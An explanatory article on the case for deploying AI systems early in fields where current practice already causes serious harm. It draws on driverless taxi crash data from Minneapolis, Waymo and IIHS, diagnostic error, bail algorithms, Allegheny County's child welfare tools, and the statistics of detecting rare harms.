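# Deploying AI early in high-stakes fields where existing practice already causes serious harm

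## What early deployment is and the argument for it

Early deployment means putting an AI system into real use before testing could have revealed all the serious harms it may cause. Whether this is justified is most pressing in fields where people already suffer serious harm without AI, such as driving, medicine, and mental health care, where many people get no help at all. Releasing a system may reduce these harms, which would otherwise continue, but it may also cause new ones that nobody has seen yet.

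Minneapolis faced this kind of choice in the autumn of 2026. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities, had been testing its cars in Minneapolis since the previous winter with people in the driver's seat, and had not yet taken customers. The city council wanted to set terms first. Its ordinance would have required each company to get a city license and pay a licensed driver, a "human monitor", to sit in the driver's seat, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, calling it a back-door ban. On October 15 supporters tried to override the veto, which took nine votes, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). They got seven, with five against, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to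 override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

Much of the debate was about jobs, since thousands of people in the city drive for Uber and Lyft, but both sides also raised safety. At the public hearing, some residents cited data indicating that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Council member Robin Wonsley, who helped write the ordinance, wanted more information before the cars could operate. She pointed to Waymo vehicles elsewhere that had caused traffic jams, got in the way of first responders and passed stopped school buses.

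Meanwhile, Minneapolis averaged 17 fatal crashes a year between 2017 and 2025, or 164 a year including crashes that caused serious injury (City of Minneapolis, 2026). *Safety data* lists the behaviors behind most of the worst crashes as running red lights, speeding, driving drunk or drugged, failing to yield on turns, and distraction. Speeding played a part in 80% of the fatal crashes in 2024. Much of the appeal of driverless cars is that they don't drink or look at a phone, though they may fail in ways that no human driver would.

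Not every city has the power to decide whether to allow autonomous vehicles. San Diego's council voted unanimously in September to ask state leaders for that power, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Minnesota law is unclear because the state has no specific rules on autonomous vehicles, and most of its driving laws assume a driver who can be held responsible for a crash. Some Minneapolis council members think this means the vehicles are allowed, but State Senator Scott Dibble, who is drafting a statewide bill, thinks they are prohibited.

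### Existing practice, comparator, exposure and detectable harm

Existing practice is what happens now without the AI system, including when people get no service at all. In Minneapolis, it is mostly people driving cars, but it also includes rides that never take place. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, told the council that drivers sometimes suddenly cancel on him, and that other blind people, especially those with service animals, struggle to get rides too.

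Judging a system requires choosing a comparator, the version of existing practice to measure it against, and the same system can look good against one comparator and bad against another. For a driverless taxi, the comparator could be the average driver, with drunk drivers included in the average, or a sober professional who knows the streets. For a chatbot that offers therapy, it could be a trained therapist, a place on a waiting list, or no help at all.

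Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted in miles, patients or decisions. A company that reports two crashes tells the public very little unless it also reports how far its cars drove. In 2025, there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads, or about one per 91 million miles.

A detectable harm is one that is frequent, fast and visible enough for a given test or monitoring system to reveal it. One method may catch a harm that another misses. Fatal crashes, for example, are highly visible but rare within a single city. Minneapolis had 26 traffic deaths in 2023 and 16 in 2024, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis traffic-related deaths dropped ‘significantly’ between 2023 and 2024* (2025). When the annual total varies that much, a fleet of taxis that added one death a year would not stand out in it, though an investigator looking into each crash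 might well find the cause. Missed cancers may be common enough, but months or years can pass before anyone knows that a diagnosis was wrong.

Some harms appear only when many systems are in use at once. The neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a fire at a San Francisco substation in December 2025 that put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's software treated each dead signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm before the car went on. The requests came in faster than the staff could clear them, and cars sat at dark intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo reported that its vehicles got through more than 7,000 dark intersections that night, and nobody was hurt. The problem was obvious once it happened, but a trial with a handful of cars would probably not have produced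 the backlog.

### How early deployment differs from its neighbors

Philosophers of technology call it a social experiment when a society takes up a technology whose effects it cannot foresee. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) argues that prediction cannot cope with the unknowns of a new technology, so its introduction is better understood as this kind of experiment. Van de Poel would judge such experiments by the principles that bioethics applies to research on human subjects: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, and notes that prediction is difficult partly because people do not always use a technology as its engineers expected. According to *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, treating the introduction of a technology as an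 experiment creates two practical demands. Somebody has to watch the effects closely, or nobody will learn anything, and it has to be possible to stop the experiment.

Even so, an early deployment differs from a research trial. Researchers run a trial to answer a question. They choose who takes part, ask for consent, and decide in advance what they will measure and when they will finish. A taxi company runs taxis to carry passengers. The people exposed include any pedestrian who crosses the road, and what the company learns about harm is a by-product unless someone makes it collect and share the evidence. The two also differ in how risks are controlled. *Editors’ Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers on experiments and new technologies, reports Schiaffonati's distinction between control *a priori*, which relies on anticipating what will happen, and control *a posteriori*, which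 does not try to anticipate everything and acts once the technology is in society. Early deployment relies heavily on the second kind, whereas testing before release is an example of the first.

Emergency use also differs from early deployment. In an emergency, a regulator or hospital allows an unproven product because a sudden crisis has left people with no adequate alternative and no time for testing. That permission should end when the crisis does. Early deployment responds to harms such as road deaths and missed strokes, which continue every year at a fairly steady rate. Since there is no crisis whose end would end the permission, whoever grants it has to write limits into it.

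Releasing a system that evidence has already shown to be safer needs no special argument, at least on safety grounds. Waymo's supporters would put its taxis in this category, since by the company's own figures they have 94% fewer crashes with serious injury than human drivers on the same roads. But those figures come from other cities. A system can be well proven in one place and still count as early in another if the new place has weather, streets or habits that could lead to serious harms the old evidence did not cover. The same goes for a diagnostic tool that moves to a hospital with different patients, or for a new version of the software in a hospital that already uses it.

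### How much harm existing practice does

The figures for roads are the firmest. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency, estimates that 36,640 people died in motor vehicle crashes in the United States in 2025, down from 39,254 the year before (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). The fall continued in the first half of 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. So existing practice is getting safer without much help from driverless cars, and a baseline that was fair in 2022 is now somewhat out of date. Worldwide, crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025 and remain the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21%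 globally but stronger action is needed* (2026).

For misdiagnosis, the closest thing to an official American figure is a research estimate that a federal agency repeats. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report Highlights Public Health Impact of Serious Harms From Diagnostic Error* (2023) describes the estimate, in which a team led by David Newman-Toker at Johns Hopkins put the toll at 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities a year. If that is right, diagnostic error kills about ten times as many Americans as car crashes do. The team calculated the toll for 15 diseases by multiplying the number of new cases of each by the share of patients who suffer errors or harm, then extrapolated to all dangerous diseases. The 15 account for only about half of the total. Earlier estimates ranged from 40,000 to 4 million serious harms a year, which suggests how uncertain such estimates are. *Diagnostic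 error is a significant and underrecognized threat to patient safety*, from AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, cautiously gives the combined figure as "as many as 795,000".

Error rates vary widely by disease. The Johns Hopkins team estimated that doctors miss 1.5% of heart attacks, 17.5% of strokes and 62% of spinal abscesses, with an average of 11.1%. The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* similarly estimates that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong. An AI system that helps diagnose heart attacks could therefore prevent far fewer missed diagnoses per patient than one that helps diagnose strokes.

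In mental health care, the harm is largely that people go without treatment. SAMHSA, the US agency for substance use and mental health services, surveys more than 60,000 people each year. It estimates that 54.6 million American adults had a mental illness in 2025 and that 50.9% of them received treatment, leaving nearly 27 million untreated (SAMHSA, 2026). Of the 18.2 million with a serious mental illness, 67.7% received treatment, leaving about 6 million untreated. These figures are self-reported, and not everyone in the untreated group wanted care or would have benefited from it. Among those who felt they needed treatment and did not get it, 72.9% thought they should have been able to cope on their own, 61.4% thought it would cost too much, and 44.9% did not know how or where to get it. A cheap AI system that anyone can use on a phone might help people who are put off by the cost or don't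 know where to go, and perhaps those who think they should cope alone.

WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of people with psychosis in low-income countries receive care, compared with more than half in richer ones, though only 22 countries supplied enough data to estimate this. The median country has 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people.

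### The argument in five premises

People have argued from numbers like these to early release for some time. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, asked how many lives the country might lose while it waited for perfect cars, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* put the answer in the hundreds of thousands over 30 years. Slotkin makes a newer version of the case. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, the essay points out, the stalled taxis made the news and the day's road deaths did not. (Slotkin puts those at about 115 on an average day; NHTSA's estimate for 2025 works out nearer 100.)

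A large toll does not by itself show that releasing an unfinished system is right, however. Spelled out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Existing practice causes serious harm that the AI system could reduce.
2. On present evidence, the expected harm with the system is no greater than the expected harm without it.
3. Further testing cannot reveal the remaining unknown harms without a costly delay.
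4. Limited use would reveal those harms in time to act on them.
5. Early use does not wrong the people exposed to it.

The conclusion is that early use is justified, under conditions that keep premises 4 and 5 true.

Premise 1 gives the reason to act. It requires that existing practice cause serious harm and, as is easy to overlook, that the harm be of a kind this system could reduce. A driverless taxi could reduce the harm caused by speeding, but a program that reads scans could not prevent deaths among patients who can't pay for surgery, however many such deaths there are.

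The word "expected" in premise 2 is meant in the statistician's sense, as an average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Take an invented example. Existing practice kills 100 people a year in some region. A new system has a 90% chance of cutting that to 50, and a 10% chance of carrying a hidden defect that would raise it to 300. Expected deaths with the system are then

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 300 = 75,

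which is fewer than 100, so premise 2 holds. Yet there remains a one-in-ten chance of tripling the deaths. Premise 2 can be true of a system that turns out to be a disaster, and for that reason the argument cannot stop there.

Premises 3 and 4 concern the hidden defect. If six more months of testing would find it and few people would die in the meantime for lack of the system, the obvious course would be to keep testing. Premise 3 is that either further testing could not find the defect or many people would die during the delay. It therefore holds even if testing would eventually find the defect, as long as many people would die in the years that took. Premise 4 is that small-scale use would reveal the defect in time. The defect has to become apparent while the system is still in small-scale use, someone has to recognize it, and someone has to be able to change or withdraw the system before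 many people are harmed. In the invented example, if the defect were real, a release to a twentieth of the region would add about 10 deaths in a full year, compared with 200 for a release to the whole region. Premise 4 depends on someone noticing those 10 deaths, which may not happen.

Premise 5 is different in kind because no amount of crash data could establish it. Suppose that driverless taxis save 20 people in a city and kill five who would otherwise have lived. Fewer people die overall, but the five are different people from the 20, and some of them may have been walking on the pavement, with no say in the deployment. According to Premise 5, neither the five nor their families would have a just complaint about the risk imposed on them.

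The argument needs all of its premises. If one fails, the argument no longer supports early use, though some other argument might. The first three premises describe the situation at the time of the decision: how much harm there is, what the evidence shows so far, and what testing could still find. Premises 4 and 5 depend much more on how a company and a regulator run the release. They can cap the number of cars or patients, require the company to report every injury, tell people what they are taking part in, and arrange to pay those who are hurt. The conclusion therefore includes conditions tied to those two premises in particular.

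The human monitor in the Minneapolis ordinance would have been a condition of this sort, though its supporters also wanted it for the sake of jobs. A licensed driver in the seat could take over when the software failed. But conditions strict enough to make early use safe can also prevent it. A company would have to pay a driver for every car, and Waymo said that the ordinance would limit its ability to operate in the city.

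## Existing practice as the standard of comparison

Premise 2, that expected harm is no greater with the AI system than without it, can be true or false depending on what the system is compared with. People sometimes apply a standard that no existing practice meets. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that Americans have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers. People who stop requiring perfection still have to choose which imperfect practice to compare the system with.

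### How the choice can reverse a verdict

The Johns Hopkins team estimated that doctors miss 17.5% of strokes, or 175 in every 1,000. A hypothetical program that judges from symptoms and scans whether a patient is having a stroke misses 120 in every 1,000. All the figures in this table are invented except the Johns Hopkins estimate.

| Comparator | Strokes missed per 1,000 | The program, which misses 120, is |
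|---|---|---|
| The average doctor | 175 | better |
| A careful, rested specialist | 80 | worse |
| The doctor on night duty in a small hospital | 250 | better |
| No doctor at all | 1,000 | better |
| The average doctor with a new checklist | 110 | worse |

A company and its critics could each quote an accurate line from this table and reach opposite conclusions. False alarms also count as harm, and a program can miss fewer strokes simply by raising more of them.

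Premise 2 requires an estimate of what would happen to the people exposed without the release. This is a reason to compare the program with the practitioner each of them would otherwise get. A city hospital with a specialist always on call would do harm by switching to the program, while the small hospital would avoid 130 missed strokes in every 1,000 on its night shifts. Comparing the program with the average doctor gives both hospitals the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Researchers still use averages, mostly because those are the data they have.

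The careful practitioner is a better guide to how well the job could reasonably be done. Courts apply a similar standard in negligence cases, where a drunk driver can't use the fact that many other people drink and drive as a defense. But this standard is too strict a test of premise 2 where no careful practitioner is available. If the small hospital refused the program because a rested specialist would do better, its patients would still get the doctor on night duty. Having no doctor at all is the easiest alternative to beat, but it is a fair comparison only when nobody else would have seen the patient.

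It is harder to decide whether the checklist belongs in the comparator. It does if the hospital would adopt it anyway. If the hospital could have both, the program should be judged on whether it still helps once the checklist is in use. But if the program would use up the money or attention that the checklist needs, the hospital has to choose between them, and in this example the checklist is the better choice. Waymo argues on its safety page that because it is privately funded, a city can welcome its taxis and still build safer roads and enforce speed limits. That seems right about money, but a city council's attention is also limited.

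### Fifty million driverless miles

Driverless taxis allow an unusually detailed comparison with human driving. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, released *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas. It excluded freeways, which the driverless cars did not yet use.

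Most of the work was making the two sets of crashes comparable. During those years NHTSA required companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot. People report far less, and more than half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police, including about a third of those that injured someone. Dividing the raw reports by miles would therefore have made the driverless cars look much worse than they were.

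The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies. Many were duplicates or updates. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported every Cruise incident. Removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also dropped two whose accounts were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

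For each of these, the researchers read the company's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They could not use repair costs to decide, because a light bump can break a sensor and leave the car unable to drive. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, but generally not if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't.

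They judged 159 of the 736 reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver. That gives the following rates.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
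| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

This comparison depends partly on the researchers' judgment of which crashes were reportable. They counted 64 Waymo crashes, including 39 that they called only "maybe" reportable. Without those 39, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human one. The team also set aside 308 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars as too minor to report. About 139 of those, or 45%, would have to be mistakes for Waymo's rate to reach the human one. The team's judgments also match police involvement reasonably well, since the reports mentioned police in 68% of the crashes it called reportable and 16% of those it called too minor.

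The result also holds after adjusting for the mix of cities. If human drivers had driven Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer.

The figures for single cities are much less reliable. Austin's 4%, from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with one more, 55% higher. In Phoenix, the comparison probably favors Waymo somewhat, because Arizona drivers must report crashes that cause $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human rate includes more minor crashes. In San Francisco, the comparison may be biased against Waymo. Its cars stayed roughly within the city, but the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. If driving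 is easier outside the city, people on the streets that Waymo used crash more often than 2.40 times per million miles, and the 35% is too low.

In the same study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice in 50 million miles, 91% below the rate for human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, 40% below the rate for human drivers, though with so few crashes the true difference could be zero. Three crashes involved cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo's cars were safer for them.

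### Why Waymo's own figures look better

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance: about three, against 58 expected. From three crashes alone, chance could put the true reduction anywhere between roughly 85% and 99%. (The page makes no separate claim about deaths, for which Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles.)

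The gap between 68% and 95% comes partly from counting different things. IIHS counted any crash that a person would report, including minor ones, while the 95% covers only the most serious crashes. Waymo's cars seem to do best at avoiding the more violent kinds of crash. By the company's own count, they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. A car can wait before entering an intersection, but it can do little to prevent the driver behind from hitting it.

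Injuries also depend on how many people are in the car. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty, which helps explain why IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes but only 68% fewer crashes overall. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and there were also 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. Empty seats therefore probably account for only a small part of the benefit.

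Waymo's page also covers another year and a half of driving, with newer software, and adds a fifth city, Atlanta. The IIHS study includes less than 20% of the page's miles, so some of the improvement may be real progress.

IIHS and Waymo also deal differently with crashes that people never report. IIHS left the human figures unchanged and removed minor incidents from the company's figures. For crashes with any injury, Waymo counts its own minor ones and raises the human rate, assuming that 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, so the adjustment does not inflate the 95% figure.

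Location may matter most. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles according to Waymo, and 1.27 according to IIHS. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap presumably arises because Waymo starts with crashes in the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone.

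The weighting is sensible in principle, since a taxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown, but it greatly affects the result. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below Waymo's comparator but only 47% below the one from IIHS. The IIHS comparison is biased against Waymo, whose figure includes injuries too slight for anyone to call the police. Still, the 90% figure depends heavily on a model of where people crash, which a reader who sees only that figure would not know.

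Waymo has an interest in the outcome, but its methods were peer-reviewed in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* called the IIHS study independent. The study did judge the crashes independently, but its mileage figures came from Waymo and its crash reports came from the companies. Two of its three authors had also worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. Agreement between IIHS and Waymo is therefore good evidence that the result does not depend on one method, but weaker evidence that the raw data are complete.

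### Other comparators for the same cars

Both studies compare Waymo's cars with all drivers on the road. Waymo chose this comparison because it shows how its cars affect the status quo. It would also like to compare them with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, so their crash rate cannot be calculated. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans have does not make a car "safe". They distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person could drive, and consider both fair standards.

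A rough calculation shows how much the stricter standard might shrink Waymo's advantage. In 2020 IIHS reviewed more than 5,000 crashes and concluded, as Automotive Fleet reported, that automated cars would avoid only about a third of them if their only advantages were perceiving the road better and never being incapacitated. If an alert, sober driver would also avoid that third, the human rate across the four cities falls to 2.7 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 53% lower. In San Francisco the human rate falls to 1.6, and Waymo's advantage almost disappears.

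This could be wrong in either direction. A driver who also put safety ahead of speed would avoid some of the other two-thirds of crashes, and might well do better than Waymo's cars in San Francisco, going by the IIHS figures. But careless drivers still hit careful ones, so being careful would not prevent a full third of a driver's crashes.

Replacing human drivers reduces harm more than improving their cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models with modern safety features. Adding automatic emergency braking, a cheap improvement, to human-driven cars wouldn't close the gap either. Waymo estimates that it halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, which make up about a quarter of all crashes.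 If no human-driven car had it now and all of them got it, human crashes would fall by about an eighth. Waymo's crash rate would still be 64% lower overall and 26% lower in San Francisco.

For premise 2, the best comparison would be with whatever each driverless taxi ride replaces. Often that is a ride with an Uber or Lyft driver, who is probably sober and knows the streets, but there are no public data on these drivers' crash rates. On a Saturday night it may be a drunk person driving home. Some rides replace a bus trip or a walk, or would not otherwise have been taken, and those add traffic, as do empty cars driving to their next passenger. At the IIHS rates, a driverless taxi would have to drive more than three miles for every mile of human driving it replaced before crashes increased. Waymo considers such growth in traffic unrealistic, which is a fair reply across the four cities, but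 in San Francisco the threshold is only about a mile and a half.

So driverless taxis do better than human drivers in general on nearly every version of the comparison, and no reasonable adjustment removes the margin. Whether they do better than a careful driver in a difficult city is still open. Minneapolis poses a further problem because the cities where Waymo has built its record get almost no snow, so the comparison doesn't cover how either driverless taxis or human drivers perform in it.

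### Bail and the outcomes that nobody sees

Crashes can be observed whether a person or a computer was driving, but in other fields a human decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. When the police arrest someone in the United States, a judge usually decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm can predict who would miss a court date or commit another crime if released. To test whether it predicts better than judges do, researchers can check what happened to the people whom judges released, but nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if they had gone home.

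Suppose that judges jail 300 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm would have released 100 of the 300. No record shows whether those 100 would have committed crimes if released, and therefore whether the judges were right to jail them or took away their liberty for nothing. Assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files can make the algorithm look better than it is, because judges also see things that are not in the file. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives a defendant's demeanor and attitude as an example of what models leave out. If judges use such clues well, the people they jail are more dangerous than their files suggest.

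Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which used data on several hundred thousand arrests in New York City. Some judges there were much more lenient than others, although they saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the people lenient judges had released, whose later behavior was on record, and had the algorithm choose the riskiest to jail until the share jailed matched that of stricter judges. The algorithm did better than the stricter judges, and the comparison didn't require guessing what any jailed person would have done.

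The headline figures in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" came from simulations of bail decisions, which had to estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime, where "crime" mainly meant failing to return to court. However, they compared judges with an algorithm that made the decisions itself, whereas judges in real courts see a score and then decide.

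Kentucky had already tried this, requiring judges from 2011 to consider a risk score. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime did not fall. Later, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a score. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that the scores did not make judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that following the scores alone would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge. Both places used simple point systems, cruder than Kleinberg's algorithm, so these results do not show that a better tool would fail. But Kleinberg's simulated gains from 2018 did not predict what a court would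 gain by adding a score.

Something similar seems to happen in child welfare, where officials decide whether to intervene in a family. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past or missed the context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match it. They did not object in principle to using such tools.

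If people make the final decision, the useful comparison is between people who have the tool and similar people who do not, because a tool can predict better than the people using it and still have almost no effect.

### Allegheny County's two tools

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used two predictive tools in child welfare. The county receives about 15,000 calls a year from people worried about a child, and many concern a need such as housing rather than abuse, according to Allegheny County DHS's *FY 2025-2026 Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff decide which calls to investigate by using public records to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. If the score is above a threshold, staff must investigate unless a supervisor formally overrides it.

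The obvious comparison is between call screeners with the tool and call screeners without it. Saxena and colleagues argue that the problem was the choice of task. A false alarm can lead to a family being wrongly separated, and a missed case can end in a child's death, so the tool has to be excellent. Public records are often patchy or out of date, and they contain far more about poor families and minorities because these groups have more contact with public agencies. Saxena and colleagues believe that nobody could have built an excellent tool from such data, and that the county could have known this before it started.

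The screening tool also had a limit that better predictions could not remove. *Hello Baby*, in which Lysy retells a federal evaluation, reports that in half of the cases in which a child in the county was seriously hurt or killed, nobody had ever referred the family to child welfare. The tool scored calls, so it could not have helped these children, and premise 1 did not hold for much of the worst harm.

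In 2020 the county launched Hello Baby, which offers help to families with newborns before anything has gone wrong. It also uses a predictive model, which uses 59 pieces of data to score each family from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be removed from home by age three. Every family can get basic help, such as advice by phone or text. The program also offers families who score 17 or 18 support from a local family center, and those who score 19 or 20 intensive help from a team that can include a social worker and a therapist. Families can refuse the help, but they must opt out to avoid being scored, according to Pittsburgh Magazine's *A Helping Hand for New Parents in Allegheny County*.

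Mistakes do much less harm here. A family the model wrongly flags gets an offer it doesn't need, and a family it misses can still get the basic help. A mediocre model can therefore do some good, even though it uses the same kind of flawed public records as the screening tool.

The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. *Hello Baby* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) compared children born during the program with those born in the county in earlier years. It found fewer investigations, and fewer in which officials concluded that maltreatment had occurred, but no effect on the number of children placed in foster care. The outcomes covered each child's first year, according to *Infants, Risk, and Well-Being* (Society for Social Work and Research, 2026).

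Comparing the county with its own past is convenient but provides weak evidence. Hello Baby began just as the pandemic halted home visits and disrupted services of every kind. The county also decides which investigations to open, and it has been trying to open fewer as a matter of policy. The number of investigations could therefore fall because fewer children come to harm or because officials investigate less readily. As with bail, the record is clearer about what officials did than about what happened to the people concerned.

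A comparison with earlier years also cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the help that came with it, which included prepared meals and emergency rent. The county could have offered the same help by a simple rule, without any prediction. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, who designed the model, consider this option in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (2025). They object that simple criteria pick out many families in which maltreatment is unlikely, which makes intensive services expensive. That is a good reason to try a model, but only a trial of the same help with and without one would show how much the model adds. The county's options therefore included scoring calls, scoring newborns, giving out rent money by a simple rule, and carrying on as before.

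## Rare harms and the arithmetic of testing

Premise 3 is that further testing could not reveal the remaining harms without a harmful delay. This depends heavily on how rare those harms are. A trial of 50 people will almost certainly reveal the harm if a program injures one patient in ten, but even a well-run trial of 3,000 will probably miss it if the program injures one in 10,000.

### What a clean record rules out

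Take a program that helps doctors read scans, and suppose that each patient has the same small chance p of a serious injury because of it. The chance that n patients in a row all escape is (1 − p)^n. When a trial ends without a single injury, researchers can ask how high p could be before such a clean record would be surprising. By convention, they call it surprising if its chance is below 5%. The limit is therefore the value of p for which

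(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If no one is seriously injured in a trial of 3,000 patients, the trial rules out only injury rates above 1 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 patients. If a million people then use a program that passed the smaller trial, up to 1,000 of them could be seriously injured at a rate the trial did not rule out.

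The limit is a worst case, and the true rate may be zero. Statisticians call it a 95% limit because a program with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the trial without an injury. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the program is this safe.

The risk of running 30,000 trials depends on the field. A hospital can run the program on 30,000 old scans without putting anyone at risk, provided it knows what each patient turned out to have, though this doesn't test how doctors would act on the program's advice. Testing a driverless car in real traffic exposes other people on the road to risk.

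### Why an improvement is harder to show

If existing practice also does harm only rarely, premise 2 requires comparing two low rates. Suppose doctors seriously injure 1 patient in 1,000 and the program would injure 20% fewer. If each treated 3,000 patients, researchers would expect 3.0 injuries with doctors and 2.4 with the program, a difference that chance easily hides.

Among 124,000 patients, the researchers would expect 124 cases at the doctors' rate and 99 at the improved rate. A count of that size typically varies by about its square root, here 10, so the gap of 25 is about two and a half times the usual variation. With a gap that large, they have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence, but they need some 40 times as many patients as in the clean trial of 3,000. This calculation also assumes they already know the doctors' rate exactly. If they had to measure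 it in a comparison group, they would need about 280,000 patients in each group.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the policy research organization RAND, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. It used American rates from 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
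|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To have an 80% chance of showing a rate 20% below the human one, if it really is | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Accepting a 50% chance of detecting the improvement, instead of 80%, would still require 5 billion miles. Detecting an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles.

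Human drivers' death rate also changes during testing. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. At the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, the required 275 million test miles become 294 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish their cars' safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

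### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo's driverless miles now almost equal the distance in the table. Most of those miles were driven in public service, so the company accumulated them by releasing the cars first.

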